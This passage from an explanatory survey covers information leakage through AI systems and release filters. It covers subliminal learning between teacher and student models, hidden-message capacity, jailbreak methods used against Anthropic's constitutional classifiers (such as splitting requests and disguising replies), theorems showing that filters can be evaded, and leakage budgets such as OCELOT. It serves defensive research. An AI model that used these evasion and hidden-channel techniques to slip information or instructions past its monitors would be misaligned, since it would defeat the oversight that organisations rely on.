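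Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile quirk of these adapters. In one of their experiments, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of answers when it had the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was about 13 per cent, not far above the 9 per cent of an untrained model. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about adapters. After adjusting the training speed for each adapter size, they found that full training can also transfer the trait but needs far more data. The dependence on opening instructions is a separate finding, and it suggests that a tester who doesn't use the instructions from training could easily miss a trait.

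Cloud and colleagues found the effect in number sequences only when teacher and student started from the same base model. They had a theoretical reason to expect this, since training a copy of a model on the teacher's output should push the copy in the direction the teacher had already moved. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on small models and found that the effect was much weaker, but still present, without a shared base. The paper counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student did. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal, for successful runs only.

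| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability, so transfer may be weaker in practice.

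Attempts to detect the trait in the data have had mixed results. The format check in the original design removes every word, and the trait survives. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the replies in such experiments look innocuous to people and to other language models. Feng and colleagues also studied a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions. A language model that knows the teacher's preference removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of it, but students trained on the rest still acquire the preference. Later researchers found that people and language models can often identify the preference from the remaining answers. This may explain why phantom transfer also works between unrelated models, since a faint hint in English means much the same to any of them.

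The signal is hard to remove by discarding parts of it. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach (2026)*, students picked up the teacher's preference even when they learned from only a small random selection of the numbers inside the teacher. The preference largely disappeared only when a single number was left.

These experiments matter most to an organisation that wants to release transcripts for training models elsewhere. They are weak evidence that secrets can leak this way, because the traits were mostly preferences. A student that reveals which of sixteen animals its teacher preferred has received only four bits of information from thousands of replies. *Subliminal Steering* used a stronger method of influencing the teacher and transferred specific phrases of several words, which is closer to leaking a fact. The evidence that behaviour can be transferred is stronger. Even when a filter correctly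 finds nothing sensitive in any item of a dataset, training on the whole dataset can still change a model.

### Reducing what a release can carry

An organisation that can't detect hidden messages can still reduce the space available for them. If the harbour summary has twenty sentences with eight possible wordings each, the choice of wordings could carry 60 hidden bits. If the sentences could go in any order, the order could carry another 61. The table compares four countermeasures by how much of this space each would leave.

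| Countermeasure | Hidden capacity that remains | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 bits a summary | Nothing |
| Fixed form | At most 22 bits a form | Remarks that fit no field |
| Rewriting in a standard wording and order | Choice of which facts to include | Nuance, and accuracy if the rewriter errs |
| Limit of ten summaries a day | 1,210 bits a day | Time, on busy days |
| Release at fixed times | 121 bits a summary, but none in the timing | Time, on every item |

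*Fixed forms* set the firmest limit on how much information can be hidden. Suppose a form allows 200 ports, depths from 0 to 40 metres in steps of 0.1, up to 20 cranes, and three ratings for road access. There are then about 5 million possible forms, so each can carry at most about 22 bits. This limit holds however clever the sender is, because only the form is released. In practice, a sender who wants to stay unnoticed has less room, since a badly wrong depth would soon be discovered, for example when a ship ran aground. The last digit of the depth is a better hiding place. Rounding to whole metres would remove about three bits, but it might also keep a ship that needs 11.3 metres out of a harbour that has 11.5. Restricting releases to such simple types can also shape the design of a whole system.

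*Rewriting* the text with an independent model undermines the assumption that it arrives unaltered. This removes all the wording's capacity to carry hidden information only if the rewriter gives identical wording to every version of a sentence with the same meaning. A rewriter that paraphrases one sentence at a time may preserve part of the sender's choice of wording, and no rewriter can determine why the sender mentioned the cranes but left out the fuel depot. The rewriter must also be outside the sender's control, or it could add a hidden message. Rewritten text can remain almost as useful, as it did when Xin and colleagues paraphrased patient descriptions, though they were testing privacy and not hidden messages.

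Few studies have measured how much hidden information rewriting removes. Tang and colleagues did so for number sequences. They replaced every number in the replies with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a reply. This destroyed the order of the numbers and any connection with the question, yet 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer survived in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A rewriter that preserves how often each word appears may therefore remove nearly all of a signal or hardly any, depending on the model.

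*Rate limits* delay a leak without preventing it. They work best for large secrets and for secrets that expire, such as plans for an operation that will soon be over. They don't protect a yes-or-no fact, because the first summary released can reveal it. For training data, the relevant limit is on the number of distinct examples, because Feng and colleagues found that more distinct examples strengthened the transfer, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

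The limit must also reflect how much each example reveals. When Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 did. Part of this signal was not well hidden, because the probabilities included those for animal names, and removing those names sharply reduced the effect. An organisation can prevent this much faster transfer by releasing only the words and keeping the probabilities on the restricted side, which makes no difference to anyone who just wants to read the summary.

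*Delays* affect only the timing of answers, so an organisation that also worries about wording needs a separate measure for it. If a model takes between 2 and 30 seconds to answer, releasing every answer after exactly 30 seconds removes the information in the response time, but users always wait the full 30 seconds. Random delays like the Pump's shorten the wait but leave some capacity for hidden information.

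Developers who receive the data can also reduce hidden influence by using a student with a different base model from the teacher's. In Tang and colleagues' tests with number sequences, this reduced the typical gain from 35 percentage points to fewer than three, and it restricts only the developers' choice of base model. Feng and colleagues instead limited how far training could change the student, using small adapters and penalties on large changes, but both methods strengthened the transfer.

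## How well do classifiers hold up against deliberate evasion?

Hiding a message perfectly requires a shared key and control of the software that picks the words. A disloyal analyst who has neither can still try rewording the secret until the filter releases it. A filter that caught 99 per cent of restricted items in testing may catch far fewer of these reworded ones, because nobody wrote the test items to get past it.

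### Average error and worst-case error

A measured miss rate is an average over ordinary traffic, but the worst case matters more when an adversary chooses the items. For a secret *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the set of all possible pages from which the intended reader could learn *s*. If the secret is the night watch on the harbour, the set includes the analyst's original remark, a translation of it, a complaint about unused moorings, and a huge number of pages that nobody has written. The filter's worst-case error on *s* is 1 if it releases any page in *V*(*s*) and 0 if it blocks them all.

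A filter that misses 1 per cent of restricted items on average can still have a worst-case error of 1 for every secret it protects, meaning that for each secret there is at least one page revealing it that the filter would always let through. These may be pages that hardly anybody would write by accident.

Someone still has to find such a page, so it matters how long the search takes. Suppose a sender tries *k* different wordings and each has an independent chance *m* of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

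1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If *m*, the chance that a single attempt gets through, is 1 per cent and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent after three attempts, 50 per cent after 69 and 95 per cent after 300. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures may be too high or too low. A filter that has learned to recognise the important information about the berth may catch every ordinary rewording, in which case more rewording won't help. But a sender who learns from each refusal will do better than one who guesses. In 2025 researchers reported that defences which had done well against a fixed set of attacks did worse against attackers who adapted to them.

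### What the sender knows

A sender inside the restricted environment has advantages that an outsider attacking a chatbot lacks. The sender already has the secret and only needs to get it out. The sender can also write for a particular reader, who may understand an allusion that nobody else would. If the boundary reports its verdicts, each refusal helps the sender work out what the filter blocks. A sender with a copy of the filter can test drafts privately and submit only one that passes, so the guard's log will contain only that approved page.

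An attacker also needs to evade the filter only once. A chatbot company that discovers a new evasion can retrain its classifier and prevent most of the later harm, but retraining a release filter can't recover data that has already been released, such as the page about the berth.

An organisation can make evasion harder by keeping the filter's weights from its staff, giving no reasons for refusals, and sending anything that fails twice to a human reviewer. These measures also hinder honest analysts, who need to know what to fix. A limit on resubmissions does little against a tampered model that writes a thousand summaries a day, since each new summary is another attempt.

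Norwegian researchers raised the problem when learned checkers for military guards were still new. In *Security Challenges with Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, Engelstad (2015) observed that research was moving from the rigid Bell-LaPadula rules towards policies based on detailed metadata. He raised security concerns about combining these policies with the automatic tools that guards would need to produce and process the metadata. Kongsgård and colleagues noted in 2016 that few studies had tested automatic classification on sensitive text that somebody had summarised or rewritten. In 2017, they warned that naive learned checkers could be manipulated. For example, if a classifier counts words, a sender can use harmless words to outweigh the incriminating ones.

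### Anthropic's filters against paid attackers

The most detailed measurements of evasion come from Anthropic, which built filters to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested its own product, but it paid outsiders to try to break the filters and published many of the failures. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works on most questions in a field.

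*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, both of them language models with extra training. One checks the user's request. The other checks the model's reply after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

The filters' training data starts from a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes requests and replies of every kind on the list. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples to add variety, and another model generates new attacks. The training data also includes harmless requests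 from outside contractors, so that the filters learn what not to block.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), though this figure is partly self-reported and may be too high. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six.

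The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict system for chemical weapons only, which needed less computation. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent, and it cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. No human attackers had targeted this second system, so the prototype's thousands of hours of human testing do not show that a filter with such a low refusal rate can withstand human attack.

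A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks on the two-filter design at a usable setting, with a refusal rate of about 0.1 per cent on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own count. Some attacks split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to give replies that looked harmless when a filter checked them without the request.

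Anthropic's remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50 per cent more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues next added a small classifier that checked every exchange first and passed on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. In the final version, the first check is done by a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores together decided the outcome.

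The table compares the designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Serious flaws | Attackers' queries | Flaws per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
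| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are large and well established. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few flaws. If the final design had the same flaw rate as the one above it in the table, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of attackers finding at most one flaw in 198,000 queries. With the flaw rate of the original pair of filters, the chance would be about 12 per cent. Both figures treat queries as independent, which they are not. The questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests.

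Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody found one for the third design during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort, so how robust a filter appears depends partly on who has attacked it.

### What carries over to releasing data

These filters protect against a user who needs a lot of help. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a weapons project that takes many steps. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent, and it falls further with each additional step.

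A sender with one secret needs to get past the classifier only once. Each extra attempt improves the odds, and a single released page can do all the damage. The prototype failed by that standard, because attackers got a sufficiently detailed answer to even the hardest question in four reports and to the easiest in more than 30. The absence of a universal jailbreak should therefore give little reassurance to an organisation that wants to protect a yes-or-no fact.

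Disguising requests and replies also makes a chatbot worse at solving the hard problems an attacker may want help with. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scrambled requests and replies, and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under the other. The analyst doesn't need a problem solved, and a short fact is likely to remain readable under a disguise that would ruin a long chain of reasoning.

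The training method would also be harder to use. A language model can write thousands of examples of forbidden chemistry because it learned chemistry from public text. It has no such knowledge of the harbour, so officials would have to write the secrets into the constitution and update it whenever an operation began or ended.

The refusal rates are probably the figures that transfer least well to a classified network. Most people ask Claude about nothing resembling a weapon, so a filter can refuse 0.05 per cent of all traffic but a much larger share of legitimate questions on nearby subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Almost every page on a classified network concerns something close to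 a secret, so nearly all its traffic is like those chemistry questions.

Some of the engineering should carry over well to release filters. A filter given the analyst's question and the field reports is more likely to interpret the summary correctly than one given the summary alone, just as the exchange classifier did better when it was also given the request. The extra context doesn't help against a code that the sender and the reader agreed on elsewhere.

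Combining different kinds of filter also looks promising. On attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. Officials ask for this kind of independence between the filters in a guard. But an organisation can use a probe only on text from a model whose internal numbers it can read, so a summary that the analyst typed by hand would need a different second filter.

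A release filter has one advantage over a chatbot's filter because it can hold the whole page until it has finished checking. A chatbot shows users its reply while the filter is still checking it. In the 2025 tests, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful content, which is enough for several short remarks. Testers would need to check that a release filter's software does hold the page.

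### Can a filter judge meaning at all?

The Anthropic results leave open whether a much better classifier could solve the problem. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no classifier that has to judge what a text means can solve it. They use "censorship" for any method that restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. *Syntactic* censorship checks for patterns such as listed words, while *semantic* censorship checks meaning.

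Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, which language models can write. By Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore recognise every harmful program. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas real computers and their inputs are finite. Still, the theorem fits the experience of antivirus researchers, who have never found a reliable general test for malicious code.

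Their other argument applies to texts of limited length. They reason that if a page is forbidden, any coded version that the reader can decode must also be forbidden. Suppose only four pages are possible, of which A and B are allowed and C and D are forbidden. Under a code that writes C as A and D as B, both allowed pages carry forbidden content. Because the reader might know this code, the filter must block A and B as well. The same reasoning works for any number of pages, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

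The argument assumes that the model can apply any code it is told to use, that the reader may know any code, and that the filter works from the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say their result for outputs doesn't cover filters that also read the request or methods that use the model's internal numbers, and Anthropic's 2026 design does both.

The theorem's definition of "forbidden" is more doubtful. It counts a page as forbidden if somebody *might* decode it into a secret, so even the words "road access good" are forbidden. An organisation will usually care more about how likely such a code is and how much information it could carry. The theorem does show that a filter reading only the page can't guarantee that the page has no second meaning for its reader.

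A narrow format avoids much of the difficulty, because a form with 5 million possible versions can carry at most about 22 bits, however the reader decodes it. But Glukhov and colleagues show that repeated requests can undo this. In their worst case, a user who may send any request can extract a text of any length, one bit at a time, from a system that permits only two replies. Extracting a 256-bit key through the 22-bit form would take twelve releases. Glukhov and colleagues suggest also restricting requests to an approved list, so that the provider could in principle check every combination in advance. They concede that this turns the model into a large lookup table and that the checking could be unreasonably expensive.

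### Filters weaker than the model they check

A filter normally has to use much less computing time than the model it protects. The main theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference makes the filter vulnerable.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and asks for the result of squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

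*f*(*n*, *r*) = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

With *n* = 35, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, the successive results are 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11, so the answer is 11. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can use a shortcut that takes three squarings. In a real puzzle, *n* is enormous and *t* may be in the billions. The maker has the answer almost at once, but everyone else must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. Cryptographers believe there is no faster way, though nobody has proved it.

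In the theorem, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the answer to such a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. For the harbour, the risk would be in incoming material, such as a field report that an outsider has tampered with.

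The theorem proves that such models can exist. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden puzzles, which no ordinary model is known to do. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but point out that weaknesses that seemed contrived have turned out to be real before, as when a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016 through a flaw people had thought theoretical.

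The theorem also requires innocent prompts to be highly varied, because the encrypted instruction has to fit into the choices an honest writer might make, and a 22-bit form is too small to hold one. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still need the untrusted model, and how the filter itself could be trusted. The first question is easy to answer at a boundary, where the sender may be a person or one of several models from different companies, and the filter can't do all their jobs. The second is harder, because a capable filter may have been tampered with too.

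But more computing time is not always enough. In another of their theorems, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and no filter with a practical running time can detect the harmful prompts. A separate theorem covers outputs and holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the judge that determines how harmful an output is. In the proof, that judge can solve puzzles that are far too hard for either of them. The nearest equivalent in the harbour case is an accomplice with a key, who can read something in the summary that the filter can't.

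Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that some access to its internals is necessary. Anthropic's probe reads internal numbers that the model computes while producing its answer, so it could in principle detect signs of a hidden instruction that the model had already decoded. The red-teaming tested only unmodified Claude models, so it does not show whether a probe would detect those signs in a model that someone had deliberately tampered with.

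## Can the total amount of leaked information be limited?

Even if no filter can catch every page that reveals a secret, an organisation can try to limit how much the released pages reveal in total. Under such a limit, called a *leakage budget*, the amount leaked by each release counts towards the total, and releases stop when the total reaches the limit. To set a budget, the organisation needs a way to measure a leak and a way to add up the leaks from many releases.

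### Measuring a leak by how much it helps a guesser

Suppose somebody is watching one of the harbour's 16 berths, and an outsider who thinks all 16 equally likely tries to guess which. The outsider's best guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The berths lie along four quays, four to a quay. If a released page reveals the quay, the chance rises to 1 in 4. This is an increase by a factor of 4, or 2², so the page has leaked 2 bits. If a second page reveals that the berth is the third along its quay, the chance rises by another factor of 4, to certainty, and another 2 bits leak. The total is 4 bits, the most that a secret with 16 equally likely values can leak.

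This measure is *min-entropy leakage*. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the outsider gives to secret *s* before the release, and let *p*(*r*|*s*) be the probability of release *r* when the secret is *s*. Without a release, the outsider's best chance is *V* = maxₛ *p*(*s*). With one, the best chance, averaged over everything that the organisation might release, is

*V′* = Σᵣ maxₛ *p*(*s*) *p*(*r*|*s*),

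and the leakage is log₂(*V′*/*V*).

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued for measuring a leak by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. Most researchers then used Shannon's measures of information, which Smith thought gave poor guarantees against this threat. To see the difference, suppose one program always prints 32 bits of a 256-bit encryption key, while another prints the whole key if it ends in three zeros, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints nothing. By Shannon's measure, both leak about 32 bits. But an attacker has 1 chance in 2²²⁴ of guessing the key after seeing the first program's output, and 1 chance in 8 with the second program. Min-entropy leakage, which is based on the chance of guessing correctly in one try, is 32 bits for the first program and 253 for the second.

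Min-entropy leakage is still an average over possible releases, so it can hide a rare but large leak. For example, a page might say either "berth 6" or "not berth 6", whichever is true. On average, this doubles the outsider's chance of guessing the berth from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16, a leak of 1 bit. But if the answer is berth 6, the page reveals it completely, a leak of 4 bits. An organisation concerned about the worst case should measure the gain from the particular page it plans to release.

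### Counting the possible releases

A release with *N* possible values leaks at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever the secret is. The sum for *V′* has *N* terms, each the largest value of *p*(*s*) *p*(*r*|*s*) for one value of *r*. Since *p*(*r*|*s*) is at most 1, no term exceeds *V*. So *V′* is at most *NV*, and the leakage, log₂(*V′*/*V*), is at most log₂ *N*.

The limit of about 22 bits for the harbour form follows from this rule, which also applies to multiple releases. Two forms have *N* × *N* possible versions, so together they leak at most 2 log₂ *N* bits. If the receiving side can notice that no form has arrived, a missing form counts as one of the *N* versions.

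Adding up separately measured leaks can underestimate the total. Suppose one page contains a random digit, and another contains the last digit of the sum of that digit and a secret digit. Neither page alone reveals anything about the secret, so each leaks nothing. A reader with both can subtract one from the other and learn the secret digit, a leak of 3.3 bits. Counting gives a limit of 6.6 bits for the pair, which is higher than necessary but safe. A budget based on measured leaks must count how much each page reveals to a reader who already has all the earlier ones.

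The amount leaked also depends on what readers learn later. *The Privacy Cost of Writing an Audit Receipt* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calculates how much more leaks when the recorder doesn't know this in advance. In its smallest example, a recorder must document which of three facts is true, using a public receipt and one private bit, so that an auditor can recover the answer. Everybody later learns that the true fact is one of a certain two. A recorder who knew those two beforehand could use the private bit to distinguish them and write a receipt that revealed nothing more. The best a recorder who doesn't know them can do is write a receipt naming the true fact and another chosen at random. An outsider who sees this receipt and then learns the two candidates will guess right three times in four, compared with half the time without the receipt, so the receipt has leaked about 0.6 bits.

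Counting possible outputs is of little use for ordinary prose. A page of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has a limit of about 6,600 bits, enough for 25 encryption keys of 256 bits each. An honest summary leaks far less, but nobody can prove that by counting. Even the shortest form can leak a yes-or-no secret, because the secret is only one bit.

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots. They measured how much forbidden information an attacker could infer from a chatbot's permitted answers, even if no answer stated it. They proved that any defence that limits this leakage also makes the chatbot less useful.

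### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Gehani and Ciocarlie wanted for military filters, has a different kind of budget, the parameter ε. It is usually applied to a database with one record per person, and it guarantees that adding or removing a record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε.

Programs usually do this by adding random noise. Suppose the restricted side publishes how many analysts asked about a harbour. One analyst can change the count by at most 1, so the program adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero. If ε is 0.1, the average error is about 10. A reader who sees a count of 203 cannot tell whether the true number was 200 or 201, so they learn almost nothing about any one analyst.

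*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) explains ε in terms of betting odds. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain analyst asked about the harbour, the odds are 1 to 1, and the published count can raise them to at most e^ε to 1. The outsider's confidence can therefore rise to 52.5 per cent with an ε of 0.1, to 73 per cent with an ε of 1, and to more than 99.99 per cent with an ε of 10. According to the paper, the literature recommends an ε below 1, but practitioners often use larger values.

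The amounts that separate releases can leak add up, as they did for Gehani and Ciocarlie's filters. An organisation with a fixed privacy budget must divide it among all the releases it will ever make from the same data, so more releases mean more noise in each. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* that large deployments, most prominently the 2020 US Census, have ended up with budgets that are large and hard to interpret.

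Differential privacy is poorly suited to protecting a single secret in a document, because it protects individual records rather than a fact that many records share. If 200 analysts asked about the harbour, publishing a noisy count of 203 protects each analyst but reveals that the organisation is interested in the harbour. For all 200 records together, the privacy parameter is 200 × 0.1 = 20, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. Adding enough noise to hide 200 analysts would make most of the other counts useless. Bell and colleagues similarly point out that differential privacy can't stop somebody from using what they learn about a population against its members.

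If the organisation instead treated everything the model read as one record, the model would have to write almost the same page whatever the field reports contained, so the page would be as useless as one that satisfied noninterference.

### Urania and summaries of AI use

Differential privacy works better for summaries of how people use a chatbot, since analysts want to know what many conversations have in common. Clio, Anthropic's system for producing such summaries, relies on language models to leave out private details and on a minimum group size. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does a similar job with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

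Urania first turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A clustering program uses these lists, with added noise, to find the centres of groups of similar conversations, then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. Urania adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that then appear too small. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A language model then writes a summary of the group from those keywords alone.

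The model that writes the summary never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat a name from one. The model that picks the keywords may choose badly, or a user's text may manipulate it, but each conversation contributes at most five keywords and the noise is large enough to mask them. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the models follow their instructions, which is Urania's main advantage over Clio.

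The total ε is the sum of the ε values for clustering, group sizes and keyword counts, plus the value for making the keyword list if that step also uses private data. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table gives the totals and shows how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
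|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Nearly all the topics disappeared at that setting, mainly because the clustering found only about 300 groups, compared with about 3,700 at the loosest. A language model that compared summaries preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model graded them separately.

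Much larger collections make stricter settings practical. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04, which limits the factor to 1.04. The analysis still produced about 800 groups, including one for people who wanted pictures of themselves or others in Brazil jerseys. The same amount of noise matters less when groups are large. Random sampling also helps, because any one conversation may not be in the data.

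But this guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person. For somebody with 100 conversations in the data, ε could be as high as 4, which allows a factor of 55. For the 200 analysts with one conversation each, ε would be 8 and the factor almost 3,000, so Urania could reveal their shared interest just as Clio could.

### Pricing each message

To protect a single secret, a budget has to measure what outsiders learn about that secret. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, describe a system that does this for AI agents working on a user's behalf. An agent that books a flight, for example, deals with a search site, an airline and a payment company, and each needs different information. OCELOT checks every message in five steps:

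1. Trusted software stops the message and looks up the rules for the task. They list the sensitive fields, the permitted edits and a price in bits for each combination of field and edit. If several sets of rules might apply, the software combines their strictest parts.
2. A small language model, the *defender*, marks the sensitive phrases. For each one, it names the field, judges whether the recipient needs it and proposes an edit. The defender can leave a phrase alone, make it vaguer, replace it with a stock phrase, black it out or delete it.
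3. The *verifier*, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks the defender's work. It also searches for sensitive fields itself, using word patterns and the known layout of forms, and treats any that the defender missed as high risk.
4. The verifier adds up the prices. If a phrase could belong to several fields, it charges the highest price. It then multiplies the total by 1 for a recipient that needs the data to provide a service, such as the airline, by 2 for a partly trusted recipient and by 4 for an untrusted one.
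5. If the price fits within the remaining budget, the verifier releases the edited message and records the price in a signed ledger. If not, it tries stricter edits, and if none of them works it refuses or asks the user.

Xie and Li give an example with a budget of 4 bits. An airline needs a traveller's name, which counts as 1.2 bits, and date of birth, which counts as 1.4 bits. The message uses 2.6 bits in total, so the verifier releases it. The same message to a partly trusted recipient would use 5.2 bits, so the verifier could not release it unedited.

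Xie and Li include the defender because fixed rules are bad at recognising what a phrase implies. Text planted in a message could manipulate the defender, so they don't trust its output. It supplies only evidence and proposals, and the verifier makes the decision.

### What holds by arithmetic and what depends on prices

The total in OCELOT's ledger cannot exceed the budget, even if somebody manipulates the defender. The total starts at zero, and the verifier adds to it only if the new total stays within the budget.

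Whether the budget limits real leakage depends on how many bits the ledger counts for each message. The counts in the flight example are only placeholders, but they show how a ledger can undercount. If about 29,000 dates of birth were equally likely beforehand, a message that reveals the unaltered date to the recipient leaks nearly 15 bits about it, while the ledger records 1.4. The total is added correctly and stays within the budget, but it badly understates the leak.

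Xie and Li used an experiment to set how much leakage to count for each edit. Two language models tried to infer secrets from edited messages, and the amount counted is a cautious estimate of how much the edited text helped them. Two stronger models then repeated the test. The leak stayed within the amount counted in 96.6 per cent of cases for the first pair and 92.1 per cent for the stronger pair. Most of the failures involved phrases that the system had left alone or made vaguer. A safety margin and a separate statistical check raised the stronger pair's figure to 95.3 per cent, so about one release in 21 still leaked more than the amount counted. The excess was usually small, averaging 0.06 bits before the margin was added. But later models may infer more from the same messages.

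A more serious weakness is that text uses none of the budget if neither the defender nor the verifier marks it as sensitive. In the flight example, the defender finds nothing sensitive in a search request, so the budget stays the same. The remark about the empty berth could leave the restricted side in the same way. Xie and Li claim that a manipulated defender never causes silent leakage, but they found exceptions in their own tests. Of the attacks designed to make the defender overlook or mislabel a secret, 1.7 per cent got past the verifier. The figure was 4.1 per cent on a set of real tasks.

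A budget of 4 bits is also too large for a small secret. It can make a correct guess 16 times more likely, which is enough to reveal which of the 16 berths somebody is watching. For a yes-or-no secret with even odds, a budget of 0.1 bits would keep the chance of guessing correctly below 54 per cent. The leakage estimates are not accurate enough to enforce such a small budget, since their safety margin alone averages 0.18 bits.

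### How well OCELOT performed

Xie and Li compared OCELOT with five other defences on five benchmarks. OCELOT leaked between 0.27 and 0.49 bits per task on average, and its agents completed 89 to 93 per cent of their tasks. CaMeL, which either releases a field in full or blocks it, came closest on leakage with 0.43 to 0.83 bits, but its agents completed only 49 to 67 per cent of their tasks. Two filters that judged each message separately leaked up to about 5 bits on a benchmark designed to test cumulative leaks.

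The ledger accounts for only part of this result. When Xie and Li added a ledger to an existing leakage monitor, leakage on their main benchmark fell from 2.84 to 1.42 bits, but task completion fell from 90 to 78 per cent. OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the defender leaked 1.07 bits and completed 82 per cent of tasks. The full system leaked 0.31 bits and completed 91 per cent. The option of making a detail vaguer, rather than only releasing or blocking it, evidently helps a great deal.

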